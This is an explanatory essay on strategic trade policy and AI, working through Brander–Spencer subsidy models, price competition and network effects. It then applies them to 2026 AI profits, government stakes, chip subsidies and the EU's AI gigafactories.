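# Strategic trade policy and the contest between states for AI monopoly profits

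## Dafoe's question and the theory of strategic trade

Governments often help their own firms compete abroad, through export subsidies, research money or protection of the home market. Economists call such measures strategic trade policy when they change the outcome of competition between firms in an international oligopoly, a market with so few firms that each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Spencer and Brander (2008) explain in *strategic trade policy*, an entry for an economics dictionary, that the word "strategic" refers to this mutual dependence, not to weapons or to an industry's importance.

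In this kind of competition, states compete for rent, which is profit above what a firm needs to stay in business. A firm can earn rent when rivals cannot easily enter its market. A country has an interest in its own firms earning it, because the money goes to domestic shareholders, to workers paid above the usual wage, and to the treasury through taxes. Profit-shifting means using government policy to move rent from foreign firms to domestic ones. Where entry is easy, there is no rent to move, and an export subsidy just makes goods cheaper for foreigners.

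### Dafoe on AI oligopoly

In *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda written at the University of Oxford, Allan Dafoe asks, among many other questions, whether AI will become a rent-earning industry that states fight over. He starts with returns to scale. Developing an AI service costs a lot, but serving one more customer costs little. Customers also bring data, which improve the service and attract more customers. Dafoe adds that firms and skilled people gain from being near each other, as in Silicon Valley. If these trends persist, he writes, the result could be an international AI oligopoly in which a few firms capture most of the value.

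In a passage on inequality elsewhere in the agenda, Dafoe writes instead of "natural global monopolies" and gives Google in search, Facebook in social networks and Amazon in online retail as examples. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, usually because fixed costs are high and each extra unit costs little to produce. Dafoe does not discuss the difference between the two descriptions, but it matters for policy. A state that backs a firm in a natural monopoly is competing for the whole market rather than for a larger share of it, as it would be in an oligopoly.

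Dafoe reports that countries without an AI industry were already worried in 2018 that they were being shut out of the most rewarding part of the global value chain. He thought such worries could lead to "AI mercantilism" or "AI nationalism", in which states spend heavily to keep and develop AI capabilities and to support national champions, the firms a government favours to help them win in world markets. He also saw governments looking for policies that would capture more of the rent, such as the European Union's rulings against Apple and Google and China's exclusion of Google and Facebook. A ruling that makes a foreign company pay takes some of its profit but leaves it in the market, while an exclusion clears the home market for a domestic rival.

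Dafoe writes in his preface that he is trying to pose questions that could prove pivotal, and his pages on political economy mostly do that. He does not forecast that any of this will happen. He asks whether a country such as Canada can keep the returns on its AI investments, or whether talent drifts to the existing leaders. He also asks whether allied countries would back joint consortia in industries that seem naturally oligopolistic, whether profitable AI companies would leave if their taxes rose, and whether governments could agree on a global tax system to stop them. He expected these economic questions to matter most for as long as AI gives no strategic military advantage.

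Dafoe cites the technology investor Ian Hogarth for the term "AI nationalism", the title of an essay Hogarth had published two months earlier. Hogarth predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would push states to support national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. He listed nine kinds of state action, from research grants to the nationalisation of AI companies, and expected governments to move towards the more drastic ones. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million. He asked whether Britain should have blocked the sale, and whether it should try to reverse it.

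Part of Hogarth's argument is about which countries can tax AI rents. In 2018 only the United States and China had top AI companies. Hogarth noted that the ten largest multinationals had cut their effective tax rate from 34% to 24% since 2000, and that the big technology companies paid even less outside their home markets. A country that only buys AI services would then collect little tax on the profits, which would go abroad. Hogarth did not welcome the nationalism he predicted. He hoped that AI would eventually become a global public good, but favoured a more protective policy for Britain in the meantime.

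Dafoe says that AI nationalism would follow from strategic trade theory, but says nothing more about the theory. The theory dates from the early 1980s. *International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) examines subsidies to research. *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer, 1984), which the *Journal of International Economics* published in 1985, presents a simpler model of export subsidies. Two small examples show how the argument works, and they happen to match Dafoe's two descriptions of the AI market.

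### A market with room for one firm

Suppose Boeing, an American firm, and Airbus, a European one, are each deciding whether to build a new type of passenger aircraft. All the buyers live in other countries, so each producing country's gain is its firm's profit minus any subsidy. A firm that enters alone earns 50. If both enter, each loses 5. The numbers are invented and have no bearing on the actual subsidy dispute between the two companies.

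| Boeing's profit, Airbus's profit | Airbus enters | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing enters | −5, −5 | 50, 0 |
| Boeing stays out | 0, 50 | 0, 0 |

Without a subsidy, the game has two stable outcomes. If Boeing enters the market, Airbus stays out because it would lose 5 by entering too. If Airbus enters, Boeing stays out for the same reason. The payoffs alone don't determine which firm gets the market. Krugman's *Is Free Trade Passé?* (1987) presents an earlier version of the game, with a prize of 100, in which Boeing gets the market because it has a head start.

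If Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 6 for entering, Airbus does best to enter whatever Boeing does. It makes 1 if Boeing also enters (a loss of 5 plus the subsidy) and 56 if Boeing stays out, compared with zero if it doesn't enter. Boeing's managers can work this out. Since Airbus is certain to enter, Boeing would lose 5 by entering, so it stays out. Airbus earns 56, of which European taxpayers pay 6, so Europe nets 50.

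Europe's gain from the subsidy depends on what would have happened without it. If Boeing would have taken the market, the subsidy is worth 50 to Europe. If each firm was equally likely to take it, Europe could already expect 25, and the subsidy adds another 25. In either case the subsidy can be small relative to the profit, because any sum above 5 would more than cover the loss Airbus would suffer in a shared market.

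Washington could make the same promise to Boeing. Then both firms enter, each makes 1 after its subsidy of 6, and each country has a net loss of 5. So each government wants to subsidise only if the other does not. Spencer and Brander's 2008 entry calls the outcome of this contest between governments indeterminate. The government that can commit itself first seems to have the advantage.

### Two firms that share the market

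Most international industries have more than one survivor, and there a subsidy changes market shares instead of deciding who exists. Take two countries, A and B, with one firm each. The firms make the same product at the same unit cost and sell all of it to a third country. Each chooses how much to produce without knowing the other's choice, and the market then sets the price. Let x be A's output and y be B's. The more the two produce, the lower the price, and in this example

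price minus unit cost = 12 − x − y.

Fixed costs keep other firms out, but they do not affect the choice of quantity, so the profits below are before fixed costs.

Without subsidies, A's firm earns x(12 − x − y). For any given y, that is highest at x = (12 − y)/2. By symmetry, B's firm chooses y = (12 − x)/2. Both equations hold only when x and y are each 4. The margin on each unit is then 12 − 8 = 4, and each country earns 4 × 4 = 16.

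**One subsidy.** A's government now pays its firm s for every unit exported. To the firm this is the same as a fall in costs, so its rule becomes x = (12 + s − y)/2, while B's rule stays as it was. Solving the two together gives

x = 4 + 2s/3 and y = 4 − s/3.

The subsidy makes A's firm expand, and B's firm cuts back because a fuller market makes each further unit less profitable. Total output rises by s/3, so the margin before subsidy falls to 4 − s/3. The subsidy itself only moves money from A's taxpayers to A's shareholders. What the country earns is therefore output times the margin before subsidy:

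(4 + 2s/3)(4 − s/3) = 16 + 4s/3 − 2s²/9.

A's profit net of the subsidy is highest at s = 3, which agrees with the general formula for straight-line demand in Brander (1995), *Strategic Trade Policy*, a handbook survey of the field. A then produces 6 and B produces 3, with a margin of 3, so A earns 18 and B earns 9. A's firm reports a profit of 36, but half of that is taxpayers' money, so its accounts would make the policy look much better than it is. A gains 2 from the subsidy and B loses 7, so the two producers together are worse off by 5.

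**Two subsidies.** B's government can reply with a subsidy of t per unit. The same steps give

x = 4 + (2s − t)/3, y = 4 + (2t − s)/3, and a margin of 4 − (s + t)/3.

A's earnings are x times the margin. For a given subsidy t from B, they are highest when A sets s = 3 − t/4. B's best reply is likewise t = 3 − s/4. Both conditions hold when each subsidy is 2.4. Each firm then produces 4.8, the margin is 2.4, and each country earns 4.8 × 2.4 = 11.52.

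Both countries earn less than the 16 they each earned without subsidies, but neither gains by stopping alone. If A drops its subsidy while B keeps paying 2.4, A's earnings fall further, to 10.24. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice for itself leaves both worse off. If the two governments instead agreed to tax exports at 3 per unit, the firms would together produce as much as a cartel would, and each country would earn 18.

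The buyers, however, are better off when both governments subsidise. Their gain is the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. With straight-line demand it equals half the square of total output, which is 8²/2 = 32 without subsidies and 9.6²/2 = 46.08 with them.

| Subsidy per unit | Country A | Country B | Buyers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
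| A pays 3 | 18 | 9 | 40.5 | 67.5 |
| Both pay 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 | 46.08 | 69.12 |

The total for the three countries rises from 64 to 69.12 even though both producing countries lose. Two firms with little competition produce less than would be best for the world as a whole, since buyers would pay more than the unit cost for further units. Subsidies push output up towards the level where buyers would pay only the unit cost for one more. The country with no firm gains 14.08, even though it is shut out of production. The example leaves out much that such a country might care about, including whether its suppliers will keep selling to it.

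Research subsidies work similarly and are probably closer to the AI case, where much of the cost comes before the first sale. In Spencer and Brander's 1983 model, governments set subsidies, then firms choose how much to spend on research that lowers their costs, and then they choose output. A firm that has already cut its costs will produce more, and its rival knows this. Firms therefore spend more on research than they would need to produce their output most cheaply. In the usual case, a subsidy to one firm raises its research spending further and leads the foreign firm to cut its own. When two similar countries both subsidise, both earn less than if neither had, and consuming countries gain from lower prices.

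The two economists concentrated on research because the trade rules of the time restricted direct export subsidies. In their model, governments free to use both tools would subsidise exports and tax research, to undo the overspending. They stressed that they were describing incentives, not recommending the policies.

### Why the government must commit first

A's firm ends up better off producing 6 units, so why does it need its government's help? It could simply announce that it will produce 6.

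B's firm would not believe the announcement. If it did, and cut its output to 3, then without a subsidy A's firm would do best to produce (12 − 3)/2 = 4.5, which earns 20.25, rather than the announced 6, which earns 18. A's firm would therefore gain by breaking its word. B's firm can work that out, so the two end up back at 4 each. With a subsidy of 3 already in place, A's best reply to 3 is (15 − 3)/2 = 6, so producing the announced amount is now the most profitable choice. In effect, the government uses its ability to move first to give its firm an advantage.

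The subsidy only works if the government cannot easily back out of paying it. Once the firms have fixed their quantities, B's firm has already retreated, and paying the subsidy achieves nothing more. In the simple sums above, paying does not make A worse off, because the money stays in the country. But raising taxes has costs of its own, so a real government would be tempted to keep the money. Brander makes the general point that firms foresee such a temptation and act as if the subsidy did not exist. In the aircraft example, Boeing likewise has no reason to stay out if it doubts that Europe will pay.

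In their 1983 paper, Spencer and Brander offer two reasons to believe that a government will stick to a subsidy. Bureaucracies are slow, so a subsidy is hard to change quickly once it is set. A government also sets many taxes and subsidies over the years, so it has a reputation to protect. Both reasons seem plausible for a subsidy written into law, but much less so for a minister's promise.

Sometimes firms set their prices before the government chooses its subsidy. Brander cites a former chairman of the US Export-Import Bank, which helps finance foreign purchases of American goods, who told Congress that exporters such as Boeing did this. In a model with this order, the domestic firm raises its price because it expects help, and the government then finds it worthwhile to offset the increase dollar for dollar to keep the sale. The government in this model would lose nothing by abolishing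 the programme.

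## Can a state win AI profits? The case for and against

Brander and Spencer's models assume that the industry earns rent and that the firm's home country keeps it. Neither assumption is certain to hold for AI. In *AI and International Trade*, Goldfarb and Trefler (2017) used the example of search engines to work out the conditions the industry must meet for government support to pay.

In their simplest model with profits, a state has little reason to intervene. Each firm has a chief scientist, and a better scientist makes a better search engine, which attracts more users. The firm's profit is its share of users times the revenue it can draw from advertising, minus the cost of its advertising business, so firms with better scientists grow larger and earn more. But if anyone can start a search company, new ones will enter until founders can expect only an ordinary return, and a subsidy will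 just attract more entrants.

The two economists then add economies of scale in data, the feedback between customers and quality that Dafoe also describes. Each improvement in a firm's quality now raises its share of users by more than the last, so a few large firms take most of the world market and newcomers cannot catch up. If China subsidises Baidu, its best-known search engine, or keeps Google out, Baidu's share grows and its Chinese shareholders earn more. Whether the United States ends up worse off in absolute terms depends on the details of the model.

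A leader's advantage from this feedback may fade, because the precision of a statistical prediction grows only with the square root of the number of observations, so a firm needs four times the data to halve its error. Goldfarb and Trefler describe a dispute about this between Google and Microsoft. Google argued that the billions of searches Microsoft already had were enough to learn from. Microsoft answered that many queries are so rare that it may see them only two or three times, and that Google predicts those better. If people choose a search engine by how it handles unusual questions, the leader keeps gaining. Goldfarb and Trefler admit that their assumption about market share is ad hoc. They also wrote before large language models, which developers first train largely on text that did not come from their own customers, so the feedback from users may be weaker there.

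Their historical parallel is Airbus, which Europe subsidised heavily when the market seemed to have room for only two makers of large jets. McDonnell Douglas eventually left the market. They think the subsidies may have been worth the money for European taxpayers, but note that the payments had continued for more than four decades.

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, ask more broadly when a technology deserves attention from the top of government. They multiply three factors: the technology's importance, how far its benefits or risks extend beyond the firms or military services that deal with it, and how far those wider effects favour one nation over another. A low score on any factor therefore keeps the total low. Basic medical research is important and firms underinvest in it, but it is less strategic because its results spread easily to rival countries.

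A technology can score highly with Ding and Dafoe through what they call the cumulative logic, among other routes. First-mover advantages, incumbency and economies of scale build up until entry is very hard, and private investors then invest less than the nation would want. Their examples include social networks and aircraft engines. Starting late in engines is hard even with state support, and Chinese defence firms that had it still trailed the leading producers. The barriers that make a rent last also make it expensive for another state to win. Ding and Dafoe count military value and wider economic benefits as well as profit, so a state could have good reason to support a technology that never earns any rent.

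### Entry, spillovers and lobbying

The argument that scale in data will protect rents from free entry holds only if scale keeps entrants out. If the main barrier is money, investors may fund many contenders. The survivors can then earn high profits even though investors as a group, who also funded the failures, earn no more than a normal return. A government that points to its successful champion should also count what it spent on the other firms it backed.

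A subsidy's national benefit also depends on whether knowledge spillovers, which benefit other firms without payment, stay within the country. If everything Canadian scientists discovered moved freely to the United States and China, a Canadian subsidy would help the world without giving Canada any particular advantage. Goldfarb and Trefler show this with a model in which a firm becomes more productive as its whole industry grows. If productivity depends on the industry's worldwide output, firms everywhere benefit equally, but if it depends only on national output, the country with the larger industry has the more productive firms and can take the whole world market.

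The economists place AI somewhere between knowledge that stays local and knowledge that spreads across borders. In 2017 much expertise stayed close to the universities where it began. DeepMind opened an office in Edmonton because Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, lived there, and Uber opened one in Toronto to hire Raquel Urtasun. But researchers also published their methods, firms copied each other's products, and trained people moved between countries. The economists did not know which effect was larger. Knowledge has since also crossed borders through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

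Government money also gives firms a reason to lobby. In the earlier example of two firms choosing quantities, a subsidy raised the domestic firm's reported profit from 16 to 36, while its country's earnings rose only from 16 to 18. The firm would therefore ask for a larger subsidy than is best for the country. Backing the current leader is also risky. In some models of growth, leaders innovate least because a leader's new product partly replaces its own existing one, while a newcomer's takes the market from the leader. In other models, leaders innovate to escape competition.

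Research support open to all firms, universities and students would avoid favouring any one of them. But profit-shifting works by making a few firms large and very profitable. Goldfarb and Trefler accept that their argument therefore supports policies that do not spread prosperity widely.

### When firms compete on price

Even with secure rents and no spillovers, a subsidy can be the wrong policy. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in *Optimal Trade and Industrial Policy under Oligopoly* (1986) that an export tax can be the best policy if firms choose prices instead of quantities.

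Take countries A and B again, with one firm each selling similar but not identical products to a third country. Measure prices above unit cost, and suppose

A's sales = 4 − A's price + B's price,

with the same rule for B. A's firm does best to charge half of (4 + B's price), and B's firm follows the matching rule. Both charge 4, sell 4 and earn 16.

Now country A taxes its exports at 3 per unit. Its firm charges half of (4 + B's price + 3), which is 6, and B's firm raises its price to 5. A's firm sells only 3 units, but country A earns 3 × 6 = 18, including the tax. The tax helps because it commits A's firm to a higher price, and B's firm responds by raising its own. A subsidy would lead A's firm to cut its price, and B's firm would partly match the cut. The next table compares these results with those for firms that choose quantities.

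| A's policy | Firms choose quantities: A, B | Firms choose prices: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16, 16 | 16, 16 |
| Subsidy of 3 per unit | 18, 9 | 10, 9 |
| Tax of 3 per unit | 10, 25 | 18, 25 |

A government that misjudges how its industry competes would therefore lose from a policy meant to help. AI has elements of both kinds of competition. Model developers publish prices and can change them quickly, but they can serve only as many customers as their computing capacity allows, and they and their suppliers have to decide on that capacity well in advance. The firms know most about how they compete, but they have a stake in which policy the government chooses. In the price example, A's firm keeps only 9 after paying the tax, so it would oppose the policy that is best for its country.

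### Products that gain value with use

Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, add network effects, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Buyers ignore the benefit they bring to others and buy too little, so a subsidy can correct a market failure as well as move profit between countries.

The model has two countries with one firm each, but all the customers live in the home country. If q is the sales of the home product and z the sales of the foreign one, the price of the home product is

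a + r − (1 − b)q − mz.

Here a is basic demand and r is the extra quality that the firm's research produces. The number b, between 0 and 1, measures the network effect. The larger b is, the less the price falls as sales grow. How closely the products compete is measured by m, which is 1 for identical products, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for complements, which are worth more together. Both governments choose research subsidies, and the home government also sets a tax on the foreign firm's sales. The firms then choose their research and output.

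When the two products are unrelated, the best home subsidy covers a fraction 1/(1 + 2(1 − b)) of research costs, which is a third without network effects (b = 0) and a half when b = 0.5. When the products affect each other, a larger home subsidy makes a larger foreign subsidy worthwhile. This is consistent with how governments have followed one another in supporting semiconductors and electric vehicles.

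In the numerical examples, the home country always gains from this contest. When network effects are weak and the products compete fairly closely, the foreign country loses more than the home country gains. With stronger network effects, the home country's gain can exceed the foreign country's loss. When m is 0.25, the foreign country still loses at every strength of network effect for which the model has a normal solution. Both countries gain only if network effects are strong and the products are complements or barely compete. If the products compete at all, the home country must also subsidise imports instead of taxing them for both to gain. The range in which both gain is wider for research that improves products than for research that cuts costs.

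Hashimzade and Sun chose their numbers to illustrate the patterns, not to match any industry, and their model leaves out foreign customers and the entry of new firms. They discuss semiconductors, electric vehicles and batteries, not AI models. If the results carry over to AI, two countries that each support a general-purpose chatbot are in the bad case, because the chatbots are close substitutes. A country that instead supports software or equipment that works with foreign models has a better chance of a policy that benefits both countries.

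### Who earns the profits in 2026

AI already produces enormous profits, but in late 2026 Nvidia, a chip designer, is earning far more of them than OpenAI, the best-known model developer. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts Nvidia's net income at $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October, a 56% margin. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

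Net income and adjusted operating loss are different measures, and neither measures rent. Some of Nvidia's profit is an ordinary return on its investment and a reward for earlier risks, and some may come from a temporary shortage. Still, a margin that high is hard to explain without some protection from rivals. If Nvidia has that protection, there are rents to win in AI chips, at least for now. Model developers are among the buyers who pay them, directly or through cloud companies.

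OpenAI's losses do not show whether models will earn rents later, because a firm may accept losses now to win customers who will find it hard to switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a developer that sells model access to a company building an application, knowing that a rival model will arrive later. The application company learns how to get good results from the first model, and some of that experience is useless with another. If this learning is strong enough, the developer does best to charge little at first and earn its return once the customer has reason to stay. This could explain early losses, but a firm that never recovers its costs could report the same losses.

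Open-weight models make such rents harder to earn. Customers who can download a model and run it themselves, or pay one of several hosting companies to run it, will pay a proprietary developer only so much. Xu and colleagues cite a count by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models by August 2026. This count reflects how widely people adapt the models, not their market share. A developer also finds it harder to keep customers if their experience with its model carries over to others. But the supply of open models depends on companies that can stop releasing them. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights.

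It is also unclear whether frontier models are a natural monopoly. The one-off cost of training favours a single large firm, but each use of a model also costs money and customers have different needs, which leaves room for rivals. Several companies still sell competing models, so the market looks more like an oligopoly, though this could be an early stage of a contest that only one or two of them will survive. A government deciding on a subsidy today has to do so without knowing which it is.

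### A firm's profit and a state's income

Even a very profitable national firm may bring its country little money if foreigners own much of it. In the quantity example, the subsidy of 3 raises the profit of A's firm by 20 and costs taxpayers 18. If foreigners own more than a tenth of the shares, the domestic owners gain less than 18, so the country loses unless it taxes the profit. A smaller subsidy can still benefit the country, but only if foreigners own less than a quarter. DeepMind's London staff, for example, earn their salaries in Britain, but its profits belong to the shareholders of Google's parent company.

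Subsidising the use of AI can also send money abroad. In the model by Xu and colleagues, a small subsidy to the application company sometimes benefits everyone. But if the developer would otherwise have kept its fee low to win the customer, it may respond by raising the fee by more than the subsidy. If the developer is foreign, taxpayers' money then goes abroad and domestic firms pay more than before.

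A state that wants AI profits as public revenue has to tax AI companies, charge them fees or own stakes in them. Taxes do not require a national champion, because a country that only buys AI services can tax foreign companies' local revenue, as several now do with digital services taxes.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China if it paid the US government a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. US law forbids taxes on exports, so officials charged the chips on import instead, according to World Trade Scanner's *Trump Imposes Narrow 25% Tariff on A.I. Chips Re-Exported to China*. The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, first enter the United States, where Nvidia pays a 25% tariff, and then go on to China. The tariff took effect on 15 January 2026 and covers certain advanced chips not meant for use in the United States, as White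 & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains.

The sums have been small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A 25% tariff on the full sale value would come to $600 million, less than 1% of Nvidia's net income that quarter. Nvidia's interim chief executive then said, without giving a reason, that the company had stopped shipping the products. Beijing had restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong waiting for its approval. So the income depends on the Chinese government as well as the American one.

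Owning shares in a company gives a state a claim on its future profits. The US government has a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, according to Tom's Hardware. When Intel announced the deal in August 2025, it said the government would pay $8.9 billion and have no seat on the board. The money was to come from programmes that had already awarded Intel support, so the government received shares for money it had originally meant to give away.

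The 2026 proposals to give the government a stake in AI developers range from voluntary to compulsory. OpenAI has offered to discuss giving the government 5% of the company. The talks were very preliminary in early July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI proposed that other AI companies contribute too, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, announced on 2 June, would instead impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares, Fortune (2026) reported. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked the bill and warned against nationalisation, as Ma reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (2026).

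Sanders's office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion and said it could pay every American $1,000 a year. Paying about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion a year, or nearly 5% of the fund. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia would earn $261 billion in a year. Unless AI profits grow a great deal, a fund like this would have to sell shares to keep up the payments. For the United States as a whole, only the shares that foreigners give up are new income, because the rest move from American investors to the government.

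Public ownership would also change the government's incentives. Axios points out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest when it decides whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the economics writer Sebastian Mallaby mentions the theory that OpenAI offered the shares to win the government over, which would make them a form of lobbying.

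## Chip subsidies and sovereign AI: profit or independence

Governments have so far spent mainly on chip factories and computing centres, and much less on AI developers. They usually justify the spending by security of supply or independence, and also mention competitiveness. The same factory can serve both security and profit, but a state seeking monopoly profits needs them to reach its own economy. If it only wants secure supply, foreigners can keep the profits as long as the factory is in the right place and keeps working.

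### Paying for chip factories

The United States had about 37% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 and about 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). American firms still led in chip design, the business that earns Nvidia its profits. The CHIPS Act of 2022, with $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, therefore mainly supported manufacturing, where the country was weak. By mid-July 2026 the Department of Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies for 49 projects, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Semiconductors* (2026). The department had paid out $13.1 billion by April, mostly as companies reached agreed milestones. Companies can also claim a tax credit, now 35% of their investment, if they start building before 31 December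 2026.

Much of this money went to foreign-owned firms, which qualify if they build in the United States. Taiwan's TSMC won $6.6 billion, and South Korea's Samsung about $4.7 billion. GlobalFoundries is based in New York State, but Abu Dhabi's state investor Mubadala held about four-fifths of its shares at the end of 2024. The subsidies make more sense as a way to get factories built in the United States, for the wages, the business for local suppliers and the access to chips in a crisis, than as a way to shift profits to Americans.

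It is hard to tell how much the subsidies changed. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). Its CHIPS award is about 2.5% of that, which seems too little to explain the decision, and the department credits a trade deal with Taiwan. But the Congressional Research Service cites a hiring study that found chip companies began recruiting in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. Some of them apparently hired because they expected the money. Several projects have been delayed, and Micron now expects to open its first New York factory in 2030 instead of 2028.

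More recently the government has asked for a share of the profits too. The deal for its stake in Intel also removed the remaining milestones from Intel's award, so the government can no longer withhold money until Intel finishes building. Intel's six projects now count as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. The government kept an option to buy another 5% of the company cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business.

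Commerce has cancelled $7.8 billion of research awards, including the one for a national centre that companies and universities were to share. GAO found that Commerce had no detailed plan for replacing the centre. In July 2026 the department signed letters of intent with seven firms for $874 million of research money, and it will take a minority stake in each, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* (2026). One of them, GlobalFoundries, won a separate final award of up to $375 million in September, mainly for making quantum chips. The shared centre would have been closer than these deals to the open research support that avoids picking winners.

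Tariffs make chip buyers, rather than taxpayers, pay to support chip factories. The Commerce Department was due to report by 1 July on whether American data centres should stay exempt from the 25% chip tariff, but had published nothing by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, estimated that ending the exemption would cost $90 billion a year. Its members buy a lot of chips, so it has an interest in a high estimate. The administration also plans a broader tariff, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September would not apply to firms producing in the United States, as The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reports. Tariffs that help chip factories raise costs for AI developers, and by exempting data centres the administration has so far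 favoured the developers.

The European Union's Chips Act, in force since 2023, aims for 20% of world chip production by value by 2030, with an estimated €86 billion of investment, mostly from member states and companies. The European Court of Auditors' *Key facts and findings* (2025) calls the target overly ambitious and says the EU is highly unlikely to reach it. The European Commission itself forecast that the EU's share would rise only from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030, EUbusiness reports, because production elsewhere is growing too. The Commission replied that it had already committed 85% of the budget, according to Agence Europe's *EU will not be able to produce 20% of world semiconductors*, but that figure doesn't measure results.

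The auditors also warned that a few large projects dominate the European plans, so one failure can set back the whole sector. Three months later Intel cancelled a €30 billion project in Magdeburg for which Germany had offered about €10 billion. The target is also a poor guide to either security or profit. A factory making ordinary chips for cars may matter a great deal for security but add little to Europe's share by value, and a high share brings in little profit if foreigners own the factories.

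China pays for ownership of chip makers as well as the location of their factories. Its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, buys shares in Chinese chip companies with money from the finance ministry, state banks and other state investors. The third round, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two together. SMIC, a chip maker the fund part-owns, surprised many observers in 2023 by producing an advanced processor for a Huawei phone, although export controls kept it from buying the best manufacturing machines. SMIC was still years behind TSMC, but if China's aim is to keep making chips under foreign restrictions, the processor was a success, whatever the fund earns on its shares.

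### What happened with memory chips

Many of the first chips of a new type are defective, but the share that works rises as the factory gains experience. A protected home market could therefore give a country's chip makers the sales they need to gain that experience and lower their costs enough to export.

*Market Access and International Competition* (1988), by Richard Baldwin and Paul Krugman, models the competition between American and Japanese makers of an early memory chip. The model includes strong learning effects, and its numbers were chosen to reproduce what happened from 1978 to 1983. When Baldwin and Krugman simulated an open Japanese market, the Japanese firms could not compete even at home, which implies that protection had created an export industry. Japan still lost overall, because its chip buyers paid more and the firms earned too little to make up for it. The result depends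 on the model, including a barrier around the Japanese market that Baldwin and Krugman inferred from trade patterns, but it means that export success alone does not show that a policy benefited the country.

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured this learning using quarterly data on individual firms for seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled. A firm learned three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one that another firm made, but the other firms together make many more chips. If a firm makes 20 of every 100 chips in the world, it learns as much from the other 80 as it would from making about 27 more itself. More than half of its useful experience therefore comes from rivals.

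Irwin and Klenow also found that knowledge passed between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same country. A national subsidy then gives the country's industry no special advantage beyond what the subsidised firm itself learns. Experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next, so a state that subsidises a firm to give it a lead may have to pay again a few years later.

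*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), by Pinelopi Goldberg and colleagues, combines a history of the industry with computer analysis of policy texts and a model of chip production. Its preliminary estimates show less learning from experience than economists usually assume, and large spillovers between countries. The spillovers arise partly because companies such as Nvidia, which design chips but have others make them, carry knowledge from one manufacturer to another. Goldberg and colleagues stress that companies choose to share this knowledge and can stop. A state that cannot count on others to share has more reason to subsidize its own manufacturers so that they gain experience, even if much of the benefit goes to other countries in normal times.

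### Europe's gigafactories

Sovereign AI means AI infrastructure or models that a country controls well enough to keep using even if foreign suppliers or governments object. The EU's largest project of this kind is its AI gigafactories, computing centres big enough to develop and run very large models. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) provides their legal basis. The Council of the European Union expects frontier models to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as Europe's most powerful public AI centres have now.

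The Commission published the call for bids in summer 2026 and estimated that each site would need at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Most of that must come from private investors. The regulation allows the EU either to pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment or to commit to buying computing time worth the same amount, and the call uses the second option. Member states must at least match the EU's share. For a site with €3 billion of equipment, the EU would commit at most €510 million. The €1 billion of EU money available now would cover about two such sites at the full rate, and a further €4 billion depends on the next EU budget.

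The operator has to raise the money and build first, but it can show lenders that it has already sold part of the capacity. The government's commitment lasts at least five years and is meant to attract investors, whereas in strategic trade theory governments make commitments to force a foreign rival to retreat. In return the public gets computing time, some of it free for public bodies and small companies. If they use it and the price is fair, the programme may cost taxpayers little more than buying the same service elsewhere, but if demand falls short, taxpayers will have paid for idle machines.

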